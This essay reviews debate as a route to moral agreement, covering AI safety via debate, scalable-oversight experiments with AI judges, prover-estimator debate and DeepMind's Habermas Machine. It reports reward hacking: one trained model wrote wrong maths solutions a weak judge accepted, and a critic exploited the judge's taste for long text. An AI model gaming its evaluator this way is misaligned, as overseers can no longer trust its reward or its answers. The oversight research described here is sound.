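Agreement and closeness to the truth rise together here, slowly at first and then quickly when few positions are left. This makes the assumptions about truth easy to see, but it does not summarize Betz's results, because his own debaters do not choose at random. A valid argument never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so it can't exclude the true position. If arguments exclude positions until only one remains, that one must be true, and everyone will hold it.

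All of this assumes that there is a true position. That is reasonable for *p*, which is about survival. For *q* it means assuming that the moral question has a correct answer, which is what realists and their opponents disagree about. Without that assumption, the last column of the table would be meaningless, but the agreement column would not change. Somebody who saw only that the debaters were coming to agree therefore could not tell whether they were approaching a moral truth.

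In other models, agreement is a bad sign. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* describes a group that has two subgroups with opposed interests and a third option that is second best for everyone. Consensus here means that deliberation has led every member to think they prefer the same option. Fully informed members would not all prefer the same option, so the group can reach a consensus only if some of them are wrong about what they prefer. This is a model of preferences, and Habermas would say that such a group needs a compromise. Still, a group like this could easily mistake its shared error for rational agreement.

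### When argument drives people apart

Kopecky leaves truth out of his models. He studies whether rational debaters converge or split into camps when the evidence allows several rational answers. He calls it polarization when people within each camp become more alike while the camps move further apart.

The simulated debaters take turns adding arguments. DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects* describes five strategies for choosing their premises and conclusions. After each new argument, the others adjust their beliefs wherever logic requires it. The debaters never ignore an argument or contradict themselves, and they all have access to the same debate. They fit the non-moral description of ideal debaters quite well.

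The debaters can still polarize. Kopecky found the most polarization when debaters kept fortifying their existing beliefs. The population polarized when everyone argued only from their own point of view, but depolarized when they considered other people's beliefs in choosing their arguments.

The ventilator debate suggests why. If the surgeon supports his view with premises only he accepts, the nurse can grant that his argument is valid and reject a premise. She keeps her view, and his own beliefs become more coherent. If he starts from premises she already accepts, she has to give up either a premise or her view. Arguing from the other side's premises doesn't require the respect that Habermas expects of participants, though it sounds similar. Salesmen routinely argue from their customers' beliefs without caring about the customers.

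Kopecky concludes that polarization among people does not by itself show that any of them are irrational. This supports Rawls against anyone who thinks that people who keep disagreeing must be biased or ignorant. It is weaker evidence against Parfit, whose prediction was about people who can recognize how strong a reason is. The simulated debaters do not understand their sentences, and nothing in the model makes one moral principle more convincing than another.

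Voting doesn't necessarily help a divided group either. Suppose the nurse now rejects *q* and therefore *r*, while the surgeon still accepts all three sentences. An administrator doubts that B is more likely to survive, so he accepts only *q*. All three have coherent positions, and they vote on each sentence.

| | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | True | False | False |
| Surgeon | True | True | True |
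| Administrator | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

The majority accepts that B is more likely to survive and that the more likely survivor must get the ventilator, but denies that B must get it. This is the one position that the argument excluded. Kopecky uses votes with this pattern to introduce further simulations that he ran with Betz. They found that inconsistent majorities were strongly associated with diverse opinions in a group, but not with polarization. When a group is split into two tight camps of unequal size, the larger camp wins every vote, so the group adopts that camp's consistent position. A committee that includes many different points of view may discuss a question better but have more trouble settling it by vote.

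The debaters in Kopecky's models lose nothing by changing their minds. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) studied debaters who want to find the truth but also want to revise as few of their beliefs as possible. Everyone benefits if the group reaches a true consensus, but each debater would rather let the others explore unfamiliar views. The group is therefore worse off when each debater does what is individually best, even if nobody lies and everyone cares about the truth.

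## AI debate scored against a correct answer

Kopecky's simulated debaters change each other's minds, and nobody decides who won. In the method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the debaters have to persuade only a judge, so what they learn to say depends on what the judge rewards.

The two AI systems choose their own answers, so they may open with the same one. The debates train each system to open with answers it can defend. Once it has learned to do so, its users can take the opening answer and skip the argument.

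In the 2018 paper's example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither has to compare the beaches or the weather. If the first system is good at predicting the judge, it raised the passport because none of its other objections to Bali looked stronger, so this short exchange is evidence about the exchanges that didn't take place. A system that switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through should lose, because it has admitted that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

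AI debate works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They think only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting. They hope that if it does, both systems will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

### What the theorem proves

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a theorem about computation. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory limited in the same way, however long the work takes. According to the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that lets perfect debaters reach the right answer, as long as the number of statements may also grow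 polynomially.

Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some 300-digit number. The judge could never count them. But Alice also has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which commits her to a figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too, and Bob points to it. She then has to split that half in the same way. After about 1,000 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

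Let H(*q*, *x*, *y*) mean that the judge sides with Alice on the question *q* after she has said *x* and Bob has replied *y*. Alice can be sure of winning if there is some *x* for which H(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternating turns.

| Statements | Alice can win if | Problems this covers |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(*q*) | P: a computer can solve them in polynomial time |
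| One | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P, a wider class |
| Polynomially many | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

The proof uses the established result that every problem in PSPACE has a formula of the last kind. Perfect debaters will give the formula's answer. Apart from the question and the statements, the formula contains only H, so the judge's verdicts at the ends of all possible debates determine the "right answer".

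This is harmless in mathematics, where someone starts with a problem and chooses a judge to fit it. When the problem is counting primes, H correctly tests whether a number is prime. But nobody can choose a person's moral judgments to fit an already known moral truth. If the question is who should get the ventilator, H is whatever the judge would decide after each possible debate. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as only an analogy for debates before human judges.

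### A prejudice that survives perfect play

Suppose a hospital is considering a rule that puts patients with severe disabilities last for ventilators, even if they are as likely as anyone else to survive. Assume that the rule is unjust. Alice defends it with one of two arguments, and Bob opposes it with one of two replies. A fair judge would decide as follows.

| | Bob: disabled people say that their lives are good | Bob: needing more care is no reason to be treated last |
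|---|---|---|
| Alice: life with a severe disability is worth less | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| Alice: disabled patients take up more nursing time | Alice wins | Bob wins |

Alice has two possible arguments, and each of Bob's replies answers one but not the other. Whichever argument she makes, Bob has a reply that wins, so perfect play leads to the right answer.

Suppose the judge doesn't believe disabled people when they talk about their own lives. Only the top-left verdict changes, and Alice now wins there too. She can open by saying that life with a severe disability is worth less, and nothing Bob can say will defeat her. Better debaters make this worse, because a perfect Alice will find this argument, which wins because of the judge's prejudice, while a clumsy Alice might have talked about nursing time and lost.

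A longer debate might help. Bob could add that the judge believes everyone else about how their lives are going, which might embarrass her into changing her mind. But a longer debate can't remove a prejudice that she would keep whatever Bob said.

In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues reported, a neural network acted as the judge and had to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole picture each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely, and then took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in a debate. The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge a blank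 space where an 8 would have had a line.

Random errors do much less damage than a prejudice. Suppose Alice has ten arguments for a wrong answer, Bob has *k* good replies to each, and the judge accepts each good reply with 60% probability, independently of the others. Both debaters know in advance what the judge would accept. An argument works for Alice only if the judge would reject all *k* replies to it, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.4^*k*)^10.

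| Good replies to each argument | Chance that the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% |
| 2 | 82.5% |
| 5 | 9.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

A judge who is only somewhat better than chance can therefore be nearly useless or very reliable, depending on how many good replies there are. As with Condorcet's theorem, this holds only if the judge's errors are independent from one reply to the next. If all ten replies rely on what disabled people say about their lives, a judge who never believes that testimony will reject all ten.

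Irving and colleagues' formula for a debate of two statements has much the same form as Crispin Wright's definition of superassertibility, ∃*s* ∀*t* (*t* ≥ *s* → W(*p*, *t*)), though they do not discuss him. Both require something that holds up against whatever comes next. To show that patient A arrived before patient B, Alice can open with the desk logs and the record of the clock's repair, so that Bob gains nothing by mentioning the clock. In a longer debate, she can open with the logs alone and produce the repair record only if he brings up the clock.

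But W means that the information warrants the claim, whereas H means only that a particular judge would side with Alice. Wright's *t* also covers everything that investigators could add to their information, while Bob's *y* is one short statement and may be a lie. A claim could therefore win every debate before a prejudiced judge without having any warrant.

### Wrong by what standard?

Irving and colleagues also describe a game in which people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They admit that someone could believe debate works in this game and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They wonder in particular whether people can be argued out of "initially wrong moral sentiments". They suggest choosing a subject on which people tend to give biased answers unaided, and measuring whether debates of two or three steps change the bias.

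Anyone who calls a sentiment wrong before the debate begins must be using a standard other than the judge's present opinion. They might mean that the sentiment conflicts with an independent moral truth, or that the judge herself would give it up if she thought about it properly.

Irving took up the question again with the philosopher Amanda Askell in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They describe human values as roughly whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", allowing for differences between groups. They distinguish actions that people consider good from actions that are good in some objective sense. They take no position on whether any actions are objectively good, but say that this kind of goodness is "not yet available as a target for AI training".

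They still think there can be a right answer that a person is unable to give. It is the answer she would give if she had all the knowledge in the world, as much time to think as she liked, and help avoiding her biases. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium.

This standard idealizes one person's judgment, much as Firth's and Smith's do, so it differs from both independent truth and Habermas's agreement. Irving and Askell mostly discuss the values of a single individual, because they find that case hard enough, and they expect people to go on disagreeing even in reflective equilibrium. By their standard, the judge who won't believe disabled people is mistaken only if reflection would change her mind. A realist would say she is mistaken anyway, and Habermas would ask why the disabled patients are not taking part.

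Irving and Askell also doubt whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual people. They compare debate to an amplifier. It can help a judge reach better judgments than she could alone if she would correct her biases once someone revealed them, but it can make her judgments worse if she enjoys hearing her biases confirmed. They suspect that debate works only above some threshold of ability, and they don't know whether most people are above it.

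### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers have mostly tested debate on factual questions, where the judge's opinion after enough reflection and the independent truth should be the same.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in 2019. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but early debates didn't work reliably even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand questions, changed the subject, or claimed to have meant something else. The team therefore let debaters cross-examine several copies of their opponent who could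 not confer, so that a liar who had not settled the details in advance would contradict himself. Because human debaters can't be copied, teams of people stood in for the copies.

Later studies used language models as debaters and often as judges. Khan and others found in 2024 that debate helped weaker AI judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and that more persuasive debaters helped the judges more. Kenton and others found the same year that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently produce better answers than the judge gave alone. Debate may therefore have helped in Khan's study mainly because the debaters could quote the hidden text.

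Many of these studies compared debate with consultancy, and Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, explain why that comparison is too easy. If experimenters assign the consultant's answer at random, the judge hears only the wrong side half the time. Beating consultancy may then show only that it is better to hear both sides. They propose measuring how much better a system does by arguing for the truth:

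ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a system has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability she assigns to the false answer after a system has argued for that one. If these are 80% and 60%, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, and the system gains by being truthful. The probabilities come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 100%. In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems, debate rewarded truth more than any other method. Consultancy did worse than having the judge hear no arguments.

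Carro and colleagues tested people as well as AI systems, collecting 507 human judgments. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Chance would produce a rise this large only about 3% of the time. After a consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, though the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer in half the sessions. Debate helped people who had started with false beliefs, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When judges had to answer a related question after the debate, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily have been chance.

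The AI judges in that study gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall might have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the answer with each other. On panels of copies of one model, minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer more often than minority judges who were wrong came to accept it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern was reversed on panels of different models, so a minority judge who is right seems to fare better on a mixed panel.

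Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over a consultancy, in which the first model defended its solution. The score averages how well the judge recognizes correct solutions and how well it recognizes incorrect ones. Judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference.

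Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just reporting them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. It would also be hard to apply to the hospital, because somebody would have to know which rules are unjust before they could tell whether a critic recognizes them better than the judge does.

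### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

These studies mostly used models that had already been trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged them. In some runs the judge saw only the solution, while in others the model being trained also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

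Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and didn't decline afterwards. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

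In early runs of the debate, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour long texts. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting objections to 150 words, although the limit also made complicated objections harder to explain.

The researchers could tell that the first method had failed because they had the correct answers, which they used for measurement but not in the debate training. They mention value judgments as an example of a task without such answers. Developers who trained a system on moral questions this way would see only the reward, which was still rising in the runs that failed.

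### Why experimenters need to know the answer

Nearly all experiments use questions with known answers, because the researchers must measure how often the verdicts are right. But as Irving and Askell point out, developers who had a reliable source of answers could train their systems on it directly and wouldn't need debates. Experimenters therefore choose questions they can answer but the judge can't, and hope the results will carry over to questions nobody can answer yet.

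Scoring debates against a correct answer also determines which questions researchers leave out. Barnes and colleagues looked for problems where anyone who understood the question would see that only one answer was right. Several questions gave them trouble because, while trying to construct a dishonest argument, they found a reasonable case for a different answer. This is a sensible way to choose physics problems, but a hospital's ethics committee has to debate questions on which thoughtful people can defend two answers.

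Irving and Askell point out that an experiment is uninformative if the judge knows the answer beforehand. Moral questions with known answers, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun, don't help because the judge knows those answers too. On moral questions where judges are unsure, the experimenters usually are as well.

Irving and Askell suggest a partial way around this. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent about 5,000 résumés to American employers, changing only whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. The name affected how many employers replied. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could therefore test whether a debate reduces the name's influence. Such a test would detect one kind of mistake, but it wouldn't show that the remaining decisions were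 right.

The experiments also do not test what happens when an argument reaches its last step. In programming, a debate can end with a test that the judge runs, and in the photograph game it ends with a pixel. Irving and colleagues say that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. A debate about the ventilator can end in part with facts, such as how many patients survive under each rule. But it may also end with a principle, such as that coming first gives a patient a claim. The debaters can't uncover anything that would settle whether the principle is right, so the judge can only consider whether she believes it.

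### What independent moral truth would require

If a debate's result is correct only when it matches an independent moral truth, the judge has to be better than chance at identifying the true principles on which moral arguments rest. Her success on physics or programming questions is weak evidence that she is, because it mostly shows that she can follow an argument and check facts. Irving and Askell leave open whether skill at judging debates carries over from one subject to another. Street's evolutionary argument makes it even harder for a realist to trust the judge, since people may share the same mistaken moral starting points.

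An honest debater also has to beat the best lies, not only the lies people happen to tell. Irving and Askell warn that an honest debater may beat an inexperienced liar but lose to a practised one. Experiments with AI systems have a similar weakness. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that researchers usually tell a model to argue for the false answer and have to assume that it does so about as well as a system that had learned to deceive. On moral questions, honesty isn't enough, because even an honest debater could sincerely defend a false principle.

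Someone also has to be able to correct the judge. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to accept a bad argument when they like its conclusion. They suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training them, or asking them what they know instead of what they believe. Carro and colleagues found some support for using several judges. When groups of human judges took a weighted vote, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards.

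These remedies work best when judges make different mistakes, or when somebody can tell which judges are better. Experimenters can test judges on physics, but for moral questions they would need some other sign of good judgment, such as consistency or a willingness to listen. A judge with both qualities may still hold a false principle. Irving and colleagues say it may be enough to know which questions people cannot judge well. Irving and Askell would have an AI system do nothing on such questions, or leave the decision to people. That is good advice for many decisions, but the hospital can't leave its ventilator unused while people deliberate.

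### Arguments too large to check

A judge can be right about every final step and still pick the wrong winner, because the honest debater may not be able to find the flaw in the other side's argument. Barnes and colleagues met this problem, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, in their debates about physics. A dishonest debater could win by making a very large argument with a small flaw in it, because the honest debater knew that something was wrong but couldn't say what.

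*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with a number that is the product of two enormous primes. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob can show with a fast test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and no known method could find one in a reasonable time. In the older kind of debate, he has to say which of the ten claims is false, so he can only guess.

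Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable it is that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of the claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She splits that claim in turn, and Bob estimates the new, smaller claims. Alice gains if his new estimates show that he was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they point the other way.
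5. In the last round a person judges a claim small enough to check, and the payoff depends on how far Bob's probability was from that judgment.

For the ten ranges, Bob can say each claim is 90% likely to be true. One claim is false, so he is badly wrong about it, but Alice doesn't know which one it is either. She can't reliably point to his mistake, so she gains very little by lying. The paper proves that Bob can do this in general, on average over many questions, without needing much more computing power than Alice.

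An honest Alice can win too, but only if she can answer all the smaller claims correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Roughly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. An argument that needs all ten of its premises has a ρ of 10, because an error in any one of them could change the conclusion.

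The proof guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth to which she splits the argument. At a depth of 3, that is 1/256 for the drug and only 1/10,000 for the argument with ten premises. A long chain of reasoning may therefore earn her almost nothing even if every step is right. A false argument loses on average whether or not it is stable, so the method is more likely to reject a good argument than to accept a bad one. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three of its authors found and corrected the error.

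The new rules deal with flaws that nobody can find, but not with a prejudiced judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct answer as the one that a valid proof supports *given* the human judgments the proof relies on. They say that later methods should address systematic errors in those judgments.

Suppose Alice argues that patient A should have the ventilator, and her argument rests entirely on the principle that coming first gives a patient a claim. This argument is very stable, with a ρ of 1, because its conclusion is exactly as doubtful as the principle. In the last round a person says whether the principle is true, and Bob does best if he has predicted that person's answer. If the person is wrong, the training will reward both systems for predicting the mistake.

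## AI systems that aim at agreement

Two AI debaters can convince a judge while the people affected by her decision still disagree. Researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind built a system that looks for agreement among those people instead. It reads what the members of a group think about a political question and writes a statement meant to win their endorsement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine, after Habermas's claim that rational people will agree if they argue under ideal conditions.

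### How the Habermas Machine works

A group usually has five members, who never talk to each other. They spend about fifteen minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of up to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by what that member wrote.
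4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the members the statements that do best.
5. The members rank these statements themselves. They see the winner and privately write critiques of it.
6. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements. The members rank those too, then choose between the best revised statement and the earlier winner.

Suppose the hospital's committee tries this. The first model writes three nearly identical statements in favour of ranking patients by their chance of survival, and one in favour of the queue. Three members put the queue last, and each has a different favourite among the other three statements. The other two members put the queue first. If only first choices counted, the queue would win with two votes. The Habermas Machine uses a voting rule that stops near-copies from splitting the vote like this. One such rule, the Schulze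 method, compares the statements in pairs, and the queue loses every comparison by three to two.

A statement can win this vote even though two of the five members reject the principle behind it. Habermas's universalization principle (U) is stricter because it requires that everyone affected be able to accept a norm. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay about the system, researchers on an earlier version tried several ways of combining opinions, including one that counted only the most dissatisfied member. That method is closer to U, but it gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike a statement.

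The essay also reports that steps 3 and 4, the predicted rankings and the simulated vote, did the most to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed. Much of the system's success therefore comes from predicting what people will accept.

### What happened to people's opinions

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment they formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to act as mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about twenty words longer on average, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

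The researchers also measured whether members' own opinions came closer together. They defined group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching sides in every five discussions.

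Agreement did not rise among 372 other people who only read and rated each other's opinions. Something about the mediation must have mattered, though not necessarily the AI. Tessler and colleagues found that opinions had converged in a similar way in discussions where a human mediator's statement had won.

Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Where members disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Yet the revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of about 36%, although minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. People in a minority may give way more easily once a statement includes their objection, but these figures don't show whether the statement answered the objection or only mentioned it.

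The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the results bear on whether equally careful groups would reach the same answers. The possibility that they wouldn't is a problem for anyone who defines rightness by ideal agreement. There was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit didn't change.

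That is mildly encouraging for Habermas, but three of the five shifts were statistically marginal, and people who move in the same direction may still be far apart. After the discussions, the assembly was split almost evenly on asylum.

### Endorsing one statement for different reasons

Suppose the committee's winning statement is "The hospital should normally treat the patient more likely to survive, while respecting the claims of those who arrived first." The surgeon endorses it because of the first half and the nurse because of the second, but neither has given the other a reason to change her mind. For Habermas, people reach agreement only when the same reasons convince them, so this would at most be a compromise.

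The system's statements include arguments from different members, and members can object to those arguments in their critiques, so the system does more than search for vague wording. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. To test whether they simply liked whatever came last, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Members preferred the later statements that took the critiques into account.

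But the system responds to the critique, so the person whose argument is criticized never has to. If the nurse objects that survival scores reflect years of bad medical care, the surgeon does not have to defend the scores or admit that she is right. He sees only the system's version of her objection and can't ask her what she meant, nor can she ask whether he has understood.

Several critics think this gets Habermas wrong. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) argues that the system gives humans a secondary role. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* accepts that AI could help people deliberate, but questions what sort of agreement a machine can generate and whether it includes everyone's moral outlook. According to Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe also denies that Habermas wanted anyone to organize deliberation around the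 goal of consensus.

Habermas did say that reaching understanding is the built-in purpose of speech, and a person who argues sincerely hopes that others will come to agree with her. But she hopes to convince them, and she would rather have an honest disagreement than an agreement that rests on a misunderstanding. When a system selects statements for predicted endorsement, its criterion does not favor honest disagreement over mistaken agreement.

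Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that the experiments could not distinguish people who had reasoned their way to a shared view from people who had merely found a statement acceptable. Flechtner recommends a measure that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "coming first gives a patient a claim", and rank the possible policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings. The index is

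DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

Here are two imaginary committees of three.

| Pair | First committee: considerations | First committee: policies | Second committee: considerations | Second committee: policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Anna and Clara | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Ben and Clara | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

On the first committee, everyone ranks the policies in the same order but for almost unrelated reasons. The average gap is 0.9, so the index is −0.8. On the second, Clara disagrees with the other two about the considerations to about the same degree as she does about policy. The average gap is 0.1, so the index is 0.8.

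The index would reveal that the surgeon and the nurse endorse one statement for different reasons. It can't show that a group has met Habermas's standard, because the second committee scores very well on it without agreeing. Flechtner also admits that the index misses differences of power. A nurse who is afraid of the surgeon might adjust both her ratings and her rankings to match his. Still, the index measures something that endorsement doesn't, and Flechtner claims only that the DeepMind result has more than one explanation, not that it is wrong.

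### The case for a limited aim

Tessler and colleagues claim less for their system than its name suggests. They say people may endorse a statement because it fairly reports how the discussion went, even if they don't share every view in it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. The committee's statement could say that everyone wants lotteries for close cases but members disagree about whether coming first gives a patient a claim. People could then argue about that one question.

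The essay's best argument for such a tool is that the alternatives are slow. In the early 2000s, critics objected that the American system for allocating donated kidneys might be unfair to elderly people and that it neglected medical urgency. Several rounds of public consultation with patients, doctors and others led to a new formula with ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took twenty years.

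A machine that drafts a statement in seconds could make such consultations much faster. On this view, it only makes proposals, which people remain free to criticize or reject. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, similarly compare AI summaries of public opinion to a compass, which helps people find their way without choosing the route. They warn against treating these summaries as binding, and against officials using them to justify decisions already made.

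I think this limited aim answers most of the criticism, as long as everyone keeps to it. A health minister who wants to introduce the survival ranking could easily announce that citizens had "reached agreement" on it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) distinguishes public processes that inform an authority from those whose results it must carry out, and argues that binding results are risky when participants are badly informed or the process is easy to manipulate. The Habermas Machine does not check facts and assumes that people state their opinions sincerely, so for now its statements are suitable for informing an authority's decision but not for binding it.

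### Compromise, evidence or principle

Whether a machine *should* look for an acceptable statement depends on what kind of disagreement people have. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) starts with two easy cases. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, an AI system advising them should treat their opinions as evidence and try to find out who is right. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, neither is mistaken, and the system should look for a fair compromise.

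Moral disagreement is harder because it isn't obvious which of these cases it resembles. Robinson describes three ways for an AI system to handle it. A *moral* solution applies a moral theory or principle, whatever the people involved think. A *compromise* solution combines their views into a result they can accept. An *epistemic* solution treats their views as evidence about what is morally true.

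These approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose three members of the committee favour the survival ranking, while the other two think it is unjust to people with chronic illnesses and prefer a lottery. A system that applies the principle of saving the most lives will choose the ranking, and would even if all five members objected. A system that looks for a compromise by majority vote will also choose the ranking.

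A system that treats the split as evidence might put the probability that the ranking is unjust at 40%. Suppose using an unjust ranking would be a wrong of size 10, and using a lottery would be a wrong of size 3 because it saves fewer lives. The expected wrong of using the ranking is 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is more than 3, so the system chooses the lottery even though most members think the ranking is right. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to supply the 10 and the 3, and the committee could disagree about those numbers as much as about the rule.

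In these terms, the Habermas Machine offers a compromise solution. An AI debate that aims at moral truth is closer to an epistemic solution, except that the judge weighs arguments rather than the number of people on each side. Habermas himself is difficult to place. Robinson counts an appeal to what people *would* agree to under ideal conditions as a moral solution, because it can disregard what they actually think. She treats real deliberation as only the first step in a compromise solution, since people may still disagree afterwards.

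Habermas would object that people who come to share the same reasons have neither applied a theory nor compromised. That is fair when people do reach shared reasons. When they don't, Habermas too recommends a compromise under fair conditions, so the system still needs a method for handling the remaining disagreement.

Robinson also imagines a system that predicts which decisions, and which justifications for them, people would be most likely to accept. She thinks many people would rightly be uneasy about being subject to it. The Habermas Machine relies on such predictions, but its users then rank the statements it writes and can criticize them. A developer could remove those steps to save time, and the statements might look the same.

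### What the rules of discourse demand of an AI debate

Habermas and Alexy wrote their rules of discourse for people, and some are hard to apply to a debate between AI systems.

The first difficulty is meeting the condition that everyone affected may take part. No rule about ventilators will affect the debaters, so they can only speak for others. Flechtner reports an experiment by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, who gave the same surveys to 54 language models and to 526 people who had taken part in citizens' assemblies. On the Deliberative Reason Index, the models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34. Nobody had shown the models the discussions or trained them for the task, so better preparation might help. Until someone shows that it does, a debater that speaks for patients with chronic lung disease should work from what such patients have said, and some of these patients should check its arguments.

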